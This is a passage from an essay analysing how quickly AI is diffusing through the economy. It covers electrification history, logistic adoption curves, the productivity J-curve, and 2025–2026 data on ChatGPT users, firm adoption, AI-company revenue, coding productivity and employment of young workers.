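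In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan put a clearer condition on the claim, calling the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that follows from recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, superintelligence or a transformed economy. In one sense, he agrees with people who say that AGI is already here. He thinks the models of 2026 could transform the economy without further improvement once people overcome the barriers to using them, which he expects to take a couple of decades.

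Programming is the best test so far of whether AI will spread slowly, because programmers adopted AI early and few regulations restrict them. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

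By Amdahl's law, if writing code became eight times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% gain in releases implies that writing code had been roughly a quarter of the work. Earlier studies put the share at anywhere from 9% to 61%, so a quarter is plausible. At that share, even instant coding would have raised releases by only 36%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that better models alone will not speed up the deciding and delivering. This is less convincing. One of their reasons is that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code they don't fully understand, but that is a limit on capability and could disappear. Their other reason is that society can choose to keep people accountable through laws and norms. It could, but the delay would then depend on people's choices as well as on how technology spreads.

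### How factories adopted electricity

The historical case Narayanan uses most comes from the economic historian Paul David. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and found a similar delay a century earlier. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

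A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

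The larger gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

Narayanan compares the large motor on the old shafts to the hope that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for workers. If a firm uses AI to draft a report that four managers must still approve, it may save an hour of typing but wait just as long, perhaps a week, for the approvals. To shorten that wait, it would have to reconsider why the report needs four approvals.

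However, David gave several reasons for the delay, and not all of them apply to AI. Many steam-powered factories still worked well, so replacing them early would have wasted money, and electricity was expensive at first. But offices can use AI on computers they already own, and a basic chatbot costs little or nothing. Lack of experience is the reason that applies best. Few engineers and architects knew how to design an electric factory until enough people had tried, and nobody has much experience of designing a company around AI either.

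Electrification is also only one precedent, and a long delay does not guarantee a large payoff. Krugman, the economist, considers electrification a good precedent but would give equal weight to two others: the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early.

### The curve of adoption

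The share of people or firms using a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while only enthusiasts use the technology, faster as others copy them, and slowly again when few potential users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use the technology. The midpoint t₀ is the time when use reaches half the ceiling, and b determines how steep the curve is.

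The share reaches 10% of K when exp(−b(t − t₀)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / b years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% of K equally long after the midpoint, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4 / b, years. With b = 0.44, it takes ten years.

David's figures for factory power allow a rough check. If the ceiling was 100% and the share rose from 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1919, b was about 0.147 and the rise from 10% to 90% took 30 years. The curve predicts 81% for 1929. Warren Devine's "From Shafts to Wires" (1983) gives the actual figure as about 78%.

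The curve is much harder to use while a technology is still new, because early growth is almost no guide to the ceiling. Suppose two technologies both start at 2% with b = 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 20% and the other 90%. After two years their shares are 4.6% and 5.2%, a difference that most surveys would miss. After eight years they are 17% and 50%.

Both sides have read too much into early user numbers. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook did. Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short for people to change how they work and that the curve soon flattened, since ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. But by October 2025, OpenAI counted about 800 million weekly users.

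The adoption curve also depends on what counts as use. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption looks about halfway complete if one counts users, but it has barely started if one counts hours. Economic effects depend mostly on the share of working hours.

### Adoption lags between countries

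In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences between countries in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

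The 45-year figure is an average across rich and poor countries and old and new technologies, so it doesn't apply directly to AI. Newer technologies arrived sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later estimated average lags of about 120 years for steam and motor ships and less than ten years for the internet. AI has arrived everywhere very quickly, as we would expect on this measure alone.

But Comin and Mestieri also found that although poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, the gap in how much the two groups use them has widened. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having access to a technology and making full use of it. Shorter adoption lags are therefore weaker evidence for fast economic effects than they first appear.

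The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, applies the distinction to competition between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies, more than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine-based production across its industries. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but used computers less widely than the United States did.

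Three industrial revolutions are a small sample for a general rule, but Ding's account suggests that countries can speed up the spread of a technology by training people to apply it. AI's effects could therefore take ten years in one country and thirty in another.

### Why productivity can fall first

Even after firms start using a new technology, their productivity may fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve in a paper of the same name (2021). Firms have to spend time redesigning their work, training staff and organising data. Accountants treat most of this as a cost, although it is an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing, and grows too fast once the investment starts to raise output.

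Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing goods worth 1 unit a year. For two years, 10 of them stop producing and reorganise the firm around AI. After that, all 100 produce goods again, and the new methods raise the firm's output by 15%.

| Period | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
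| From year 3 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

In the first two years, measured productivity is 10% lower, even though the workers are as productive as before, because 10 of them are building something that will last. Their work is worth 20 units in total. If the firm needs 4 units a year to cover interest and upkeep on that investment, the true output from year 3 is 111, not 115. Measured productivity jumps by 28% between years 2 and 3, but the real gain is 11%.

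Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% above the official figure. Weak productivity growth in AI's first years is therefore compatible with large gains later.

Disappointing results are equally compatible with AI not being very useful, so the J-curve could become an excuse for any of them. One way to tell the cases apart is to look at what firms are investing in. If AI is on the low part of the J, many firms should be spending heavily on redesigning their work. If they have only bought subscriptions, there is little hidden investment to pay off later.

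### No wiring to install

The simplest objection is that AI doesn't face the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. To switch to electric power, a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory. A company with computers can start using a new model the day it's released, and anyone who doesn't know how to use it can ask it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet. AI's new abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, which makes adoption feel much faster than it is. They accept that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

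They give no evidence for "slightly", and David's history suggests that the cost of new equipment caused a considerable part of the delay in factories. But the example of ChatGPT's reasoning models counts against the idea that an AI that can explain itself needs no learning period. ChatGPT could have explained these models to anyone who asked, but users who had never heard of them had no reason to ask.

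Scott Alexander objected more broadly in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), arguing that people were taking up AI quickly, even in careful professions such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that surveys of doctors count harmless uses such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Their reply was fair in 2025, but it concerns models far weaker than those of late 2026.

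Alexander was also surprised that the essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement, which he considers central. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with their premise about outside limits, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

### AI that installs itself

Newman suggests a stronger objection, which is that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to reorganise their jobs around earlier technologies. People had to plan factories around the electric motor, but an AI system could itself study how a company works, write the software that connects its databases and train the staff.

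In 2025 people still did most of this. OpenAI sent engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. An AI system could probably take over much of that job, since a large part of it is programming. It would have more trouble learning what the staff know but have never written down, which requires the ability to learn on the job that Patel finds missing in current models. A company's managers would also still have to agree on who loses a department and who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

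This objection weakens the premise that better models leave the outside limits in place. Some of those limits are shortages of skilled labour, which a system that met Amodei's definition would relieve. Such a system should therefore spread faster than the models of 2026, even if laws and office politics changed no faster than before. Firms' slow adoption of today's AI is better evidence about the next few versions of Claude or ChatGPT than about powerful AI.

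### Competition from faster firms

Newman also points out that slow organisations don't have to change if faster ones replace them. Uber ignored taxi regulations and took customers from companies that followed them. New firms built around AI could do the same to established ones.

The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how long this would take. Suppose AI-based firms start with 1% of a market and their sales grow 30% a year faster than those of the older firms. The ratio of their sales to the older firms' sales then grows by a factor of 1.3 every year, so their market share follows a logistic curve with b = ln 1.3, or 0.26. They reach half the market after about 17 years. If the ratio doubles every year, they reach it in less than seven.

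Growth that fast is possible in software or online services, where a company can serve a million new customers without hiring many people. It is much less likely for hospitals, banks or builders, which need licences, buildings and customers' trust. Narayanan and Kapoor add that existing law, new regulation and the fear of liability will hold back firms that take too many risks. Competition could therefore shorten the delay to less than a decade in some industries but barely change it in others.

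### Whether the delays keep getting shorter

Each major general-purpose technology has taken less time to affect productivity than the one before. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004) found that steam contributed most to British productivity growth only after 1850, some eighty years later. Electricity took about forty years from Edison's first power stations to the productivity gains of the 1920s. Computers took roughly 24 years, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the American productivity boom that began around 1995.

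Each delay was 50% to 60% as long as the previous one. If this continued, AI's delay would be 12 to 14 years. Starting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that would make the effects clear between about 2035 and 2037, which is later than Amodei expects but much sooner than "decades" usually suggests.

This estimate is fragile because it rests on three cases and on the choice of a starting year. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the effects should have been clear by 2026. There are also reasons to think the trend will stop. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, AI has given most people no tangible new goods, and society now has more inertia than in earlier eras. A nineteenth-century mill owner could install new machines without asking a regulator, a data-protection officer or an insurer.

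Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that diffusion is getting faster. The 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the personal computer. But computers were expensive, and buyers probably used them for more hours, so by some measures AI may have spread more slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the comparison with computers and proposes social media, search engines and smartphones instead, which spread widely within years. It also points out that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies build into their own software.

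Those products are good precedents for how fast people pick up a new habit, but poor ones for how fast a hospital or an insurer changes the way it works, which Narayanan and Kapoor say takes decades.

### Whether AI belongs with electricity

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also questions the comparison with earlier technologies, because they gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas, while AI does some of the thinking. It also argues that anyone who assumed continuity with the past would have rejected every real break in history until it happened, since each was larger than anything before it. IMF (2025), by contrast, argues that the past should make people wary of extreme predictions about AI, because railways and computers raised hopes and fears as extreme as today's.

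Neither argument settles how fast AI will spread. Even a technology unlike all others may not be usable until the law changes. The critic accepts this, and concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The two sides still disagree about how large the change will eventually be.

Narayanan expects people to stay in charge of AI as a crane operator is in charge of a crane, and this supervision would help keep the pace of change human. Newman thinks people might stop choosing to supervise AI once it becomes good enough to tempt them to give up control. The history of chess shows how that temptation could grow. After the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess played by teams of people and computers. For years such teams could beat the best computer alone,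 but by around 2013 the human partner no longer added anything.

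## How far AI has spread by late 2026

By late 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week, and roughly two in five American workers used AI in their jobs. But only about a fifth of American firms reported using it, and a 2025 estimate suggested that it was used in less than 6% of working hours. The clearest sign that AI had affected employment was a shortage of jobs for one small group of young workers. People who think AI is spreading quickly tend to cite user numbers and revenue, while those who think it is spreading slowly cite working hours, finished products and profits, and both sets of figures can be correct.

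### Users

OpenAI regularly announces how many people use ChatGPT in a week. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects these announcements:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
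| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number of weekly ChatGPT users doubled every six to nine months until October 2025, then grew by only half over the following year. It reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which attributes the delay to stronger competition and users' dislike of GPT-5. Growth picked up again after August. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI was then lifting the message limit on text chats for free accounts, which may have helped growth.

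Some people went to ChatGPT's rivals during its slower year, so that year doesn't show that interest in AI was falling. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have about a billion monthly users, though TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns that monthly and weekly counts are not comparable. Someone who asks one question a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one.

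Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. OpenAI said on 2 December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, including both consumers and employees with business accounts, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 8% of weekly users, up from about 6.5% in February.

### The comparison with computers and the internet

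The best evidence on how quickly Americans took up AI comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed about 5,000 people each quarter since August 2024. Their first survey found that about 40% used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). AI had spread faster than the internet, which only 20% of Americans had used after two years, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

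A year later the share was about 55%. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) set this against roughly 30% for the internet and 20% for the personal computer after three years, so AI had kept its lead. By May 2026 it had reached 62%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

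The Decoder points out that it is difficult to compare the spread of AI with that of computers and the internet, because those cost more. The comparison also leaves out how often people use AI. Nearly 90% of AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. This means about 55% of American adults use AI weekly and 15% use it daily.

### Firms and their workers

American firms seem to lag far behind workers in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

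Part of the gap comes from how the Census Bureau counts firms. In its survey, a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

The two surveys still do not match. Even if every employee of those AI-using firms used AI, that would account for only 32% of workers, short of the 41% who use it. If the surveys cover similar people, more than a fifth of the workers who use AI must work at firms that say they don't use it. Many of these workers have probably started using a chatbot on their own initiative. They may save some time, but their employers are unlikely to have reorganised anything around a tool they don't know about.

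The wording of the question matters even more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements would probably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. About 9% of firms said yes in June 2025, and twice that share did at the end of the year. Much of that rise must come from the new wording, so a chart that combines answers to the two questions greatly exaggerates the growth.

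Growth has been modest under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. It had reached 22% by July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026).

Firms do not expect a sudden jump in AI use. In the same months, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI six months later. Such expectations used to be too high but have become more accurate, according to TechInformed's account of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share of AI users to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

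### When half of all firms might use AI

In the Census figures, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If every firm will eventually use AI, fitting the logistic curve to that rise gives a steepness b of about 0.38 a year. As a rough estimate, half of all firms would then use AI around the end of 2029, and 90% in late 2035.

This is only an illustration, because a curve with an assumed ceiling passes exactly through any two points and so cannot reveal that it is the wrong curve. Small changes in the inputs also move the date a long way:

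| Ceiling | November 2025 | July 2026 | b | Half of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 22% | 0.38 | end of 2029 |
| 100% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 0.47 | early 2029 |
| 100% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 0.28 | early 2031 |
| 50% | 18% | 22% | 0.50 | never |

The second and third rows differ from the first by no more than rounding, but their dates are two years apart. The last row fits the data as well as the first. If the last row is right, adoption is already close to its halfway point and will level off just below half of all firms.

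Earlier data also fit a single logistic curve badly. Allen reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the question changed. Growth that fast requires a b of at least 0.52, and b is constant along a logistic curve. Either adoption slowed down or the new question captures kinds of use that spread more slowly. A firm also counts as an adopter whether it uses AI in one function or in all of them.

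### Widespread but shallow

Surveys of workers give more detail but do not fully agree. Nielsen reports in *AI Use in the Real World* that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 32% in six European countries. The Stanford lab notes that Gallup finds use growing towards 50% in the United States, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a decline.

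Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which of those they regularly used AI for.

They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. Among individual tasks, AI use exceeded 20% in two out of five and 70% in none. Managers and people in business, finance and computing used AI most, and workers in personal services used it least.

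Much of the remaining gap is therefore between people who do nearly the same work. Two financial analysts may have the same software, employer and deadlines, yet only one uses AI. A lack of capability in the model would not easily explain this, because it can evidently do something useful for the analyst who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such differences if learning to use a tool takes time. However, some non-users may have tried AI and found it unhelpful, and the survey does not separate them from people who never tried it.

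Researchers often try to predict AI's effects from "exposure scores", which rate how much of an occupation's work a model could do. These scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use across occupations, depending on which score is used. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, which Bick and colleagues think may be because these workers have modest technical skills or face data privacy rules. People with a lot of autonomy often use it more than predicted.

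Some evidence suggests that shallow use will deepen. Workers who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and those whose jobs include tasks that suit AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This may be because people make the effort to learn AI for a task where the benefit is obvious, and can then use it for other tasks with little extra effort. It could also be because some people simply like new technology. If learning is the main reason, adoption could keep rising for years even if models stopped improving.

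### How intensively people use it

The share of American working hours spent using generative AI has grown quickly from a low level. It was at most 3.5% in August 2024, and the 2025 update by Bick and colleagues estimated 4.1% for November 2024 and 5.7% for August 2025. These figures measure the time people spend using AI, not the amount of work the AI does. An engineer who gives an agent instructions for five minutes and comes back three hours later might report only the five minutes. As agents take on longer tasks, surveys of hours could increasingly understate how much work they do.

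The figure of under 1% for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models was already out of date when AI as Normal Technology cited it in September 2025. Altman said in August that GPT-5's automatic choice of model had raised daily use of reasoning to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI later stopped switching free users to reasoning models automatically, partly because reasoning made answers slower. Since August 2026 free users have had a "Think" button, as Asianet Newsable reports, and paying users have had a slider that sets how long the model works on an answer.

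Even 7% is low for a free tool that gives better answers, and with a button, users again have to notice that they need it. OpenAI is now trying to remove that step. In September it introduced personal agents called dots, which watch a user's email and calendar and act without being asked. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper $20-a-month plan. Mediasat reports that a dot can sign in to websites and make purchases, though the user has to confirm each payment. If dots work well, people could get much more out of AI without changing their habits. In early December, only days after the extension, there was no evidence yet of how many people used them.

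### What customers spend

AI revenue has grown faster than any other measure of AI's spread. It is also harder to inflate than user counts, because customers have to decide that the product is worth its price.

Anthropic's figures became much more reliable in the autumn, when it published a prospectus for its stock-market listing, because false statements in the prospectus would expose it to lawsuits. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In 2026 its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%.

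Before the filing, outsiders relied on run rates. "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" (Reuters, August 2026) cites one unnamed person for the run rate at the end of July. The filing supports that figure, since $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year. But it also suggests growth slowed sharply during the quarter. If July revenue was a twelfth of $65 billion, or $5.4 billion, then August and September averaged about $5.8 billion, only 7% more. Price cuts and discounts explain part of the slowdown. Anthropic says they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so use of its models grew faster than its revenue.

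OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mediasat reports that the company's chief financial officer has since confirmed the $10 billion figure. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says OpenAI told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, while another report gave $70 billion.

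The lower number fits the quarterly revenue better. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average rate of $40 billion a year. If revenue grows steadily by 50% a quarter, the annual rate at the end of the quarter is about 1.2 times that average, or $49 billion. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year at the end of 2026. At $50 billion, OpenAI would be slightly below that, though Anthropic would be well above it.

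Revenue can grow quickly without AI spreading widely. Anthropic has about 40 million customers and OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, yet Anthropic earns more. It takes in about $425 per customer each quarter, compared with about $100 for OpenAI. These figures are approximate because the two companies count customers and revenue differently, but they suggest that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from very heavy users. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

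More than 11,900 organisations had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. Large firms that try AI evidently go on to use much more of it, rather than losing interest after buying a few subscriptions.

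At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion in revenue a year. That equals about a third of 1% of US GDP, though part of it comes from other countries. In the slowest case that Amodei found plausible in February, the whole industry's revenue would reach the low hundreds of billions in 2028, so revenue is ahead of that path. Costs are rising too. Anthropic made a small operating loss in the third quarter, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion was larger than its revenue. OpenAI's customers are thus paying less than its services cost to provide and develop, and some demand might disappear if prices had to cover those costs.

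### From more code to more software

Customers who pay for AI expect to get more done, but it is hard to measure whether they do. The best data is on programming, because software companies record every change to their code.

In the best-known experiment, run in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects (software whose code is public) they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

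The trial showed that programmers' own estimates can be badly wrong, which makes it hard to trust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves. It did not show that AI slows down programmers in general, because the participants knew their projects better than most programmers know theirs, and they mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, while the strongest models of spring 2026 had time horizons of at least 16 hours.

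METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, since the 95% confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR thinks these numbers understate how much AI helps, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks to avoid doing them without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for a third of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 17% on average. But if programmers hold back that third, the trial will find no saving. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence that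 AI had become more useful, although the first trial showed how poorly people judge its usefulness.

Other studies measure what programmers produce. He and colleagues found that AI users submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other programmers review before accepting them. MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

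The effect is smaller closer to the people who use the software. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that writing code was never the main limit. Still, neither releases nor downloads measure value well. A team can put three times as many improvements into each release, and people do not download more apps just because more exist. Download counts also miss the software that many companies write only for their own use. The 30% probably underestimates AI's benefit to software development, but it is much more informative than the 180%.

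Software companies may show what happens when an organisation uses AI as heavily as it can. Anthropic's filing reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. About eighteen months earlier, Amodei had predicted that AI would reach that share within six months.

### Profits

The best-known evidence on companies in general is a yearly survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

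More firms are using agents, but the share of firms reporting a financial benefit has not grown. The figures are based on managers' impressions, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has little reason to make the results look disappointing. The benefits could still have grown while the share stayed at 37%, because a firm whose AI profits grew from $1 million to $100 million would count once in each year.

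Competition could also keep profits flat even if AI were very useful. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, they may have to pass the savings on to their customers. Another possible explanation is the J-curve, in which firms are still paying for changes that will benefit them later. But that explanation depends on firms investing heavily in reorganising work, and McKinsey's two percentages don't show that they are.

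### Young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), they used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they put the relative decline for young workers at 19%.

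A plausible reason is that AI can replace what people learn from books better than what they learn on the job, and new graduates have little job experience. The researchers also compared young workers in different occupations at the same firm, so a firm shrinking as a whole would not explain the result. The gap remained when they left out technology companies.

Critics object mainly to the timing. Employment began to diverge around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and few firms had changed anything because of it. Interest rates had risen steeply that year, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. Comparing workers within a firm does not fully remove this problem, since a firm that wants to save money on programmers may start by not hiring junior ones. But the gap kept growing as AI improved, from 13% to 19% in about a year. Neither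 interest rates nor the pandemic would easily explain that growth by 2026.

Several labour-market studies, including work by Brynjolfsson, estimate an occupation's use of AI from records of chatbot conversations. Bick and colleagues think such estimates are probably inaccurate, because software sorts the conversations into tasks without knowing the user's occupation. A lawyer improving a contract and a scientist revising a paper both look like editors. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists this task. Such errors would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, and the original Stanford study also used a measure that did not depend on conversations.

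Broader studies have found little effect on jobs. In "Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market" (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet were new, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. The study relies partly on the same kind of conversation data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared Europe and the United States and found no clear evidence that industries using more AI had gained or lost jobs.

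These findings are compatible with the Stanford result because it covers a small group. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 7% of workers and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, the group is 1.4% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall in that group would remove less than 0.3% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Even if AI caused all of it, a 19% shortfall is also far smaller than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei thought possible by 2030.

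### Productivity

In their 2025 update, Bick and colleagues asked workers how much time AI saved them and calculated that it could have raised American labour productivity (output per hour) by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Official statistics are consistent with an effect of that size. Productivity grew by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. The faster growth left productivity almost 1.9% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

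The match between these two numbers is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The time savings are workers' own estimates, and METR's trial showed that workers can think AI saved them time when it slowed them down. Some people also spend the saved time on breaks instead of more work. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that an extra 0.7 percentage points over less than three years is not unusual. American productivity grew faster than this for about a decade after 1995, probably because of computers.

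The comparison of Europe and the United States gives somewhat better evidence. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in both places. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI was the cause. Information technology and finance use a lot of AI, but their productivity often grew quickly before AI existed, and well-run firms may both adopt AI sooner and improve faster for other reasons.

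All of this evidence is also about older AI. The productivity figures end in mid-2025, when a frontier model could do an hour or two of a programmer's work, and most of the surveys end in spring or summer 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which nearly doubled the best previous score on freelance projects, came out in November. Any effect it has on firms' output could not show up in the statistics before 2027.

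## What would hold back such AI once it existed

The slow adoption of today's AI is weak evidence of how fast the world would change once a system met Amodei's definition. He expects an outcome between two extremes, varying from field to field. At one extreme, AI would solve every scientific and engineering problem almost at once and transform the world in days. At the other, better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because real-world data and social factors already limit the pace of progress.

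In biology, Dario Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on much faster clinical trials. Estimates of the economic gain from AI range from less than 1% over a decade to more than 10% a year. The main disagreement is over how far abundant thinking can make up for whatever stays scarce.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

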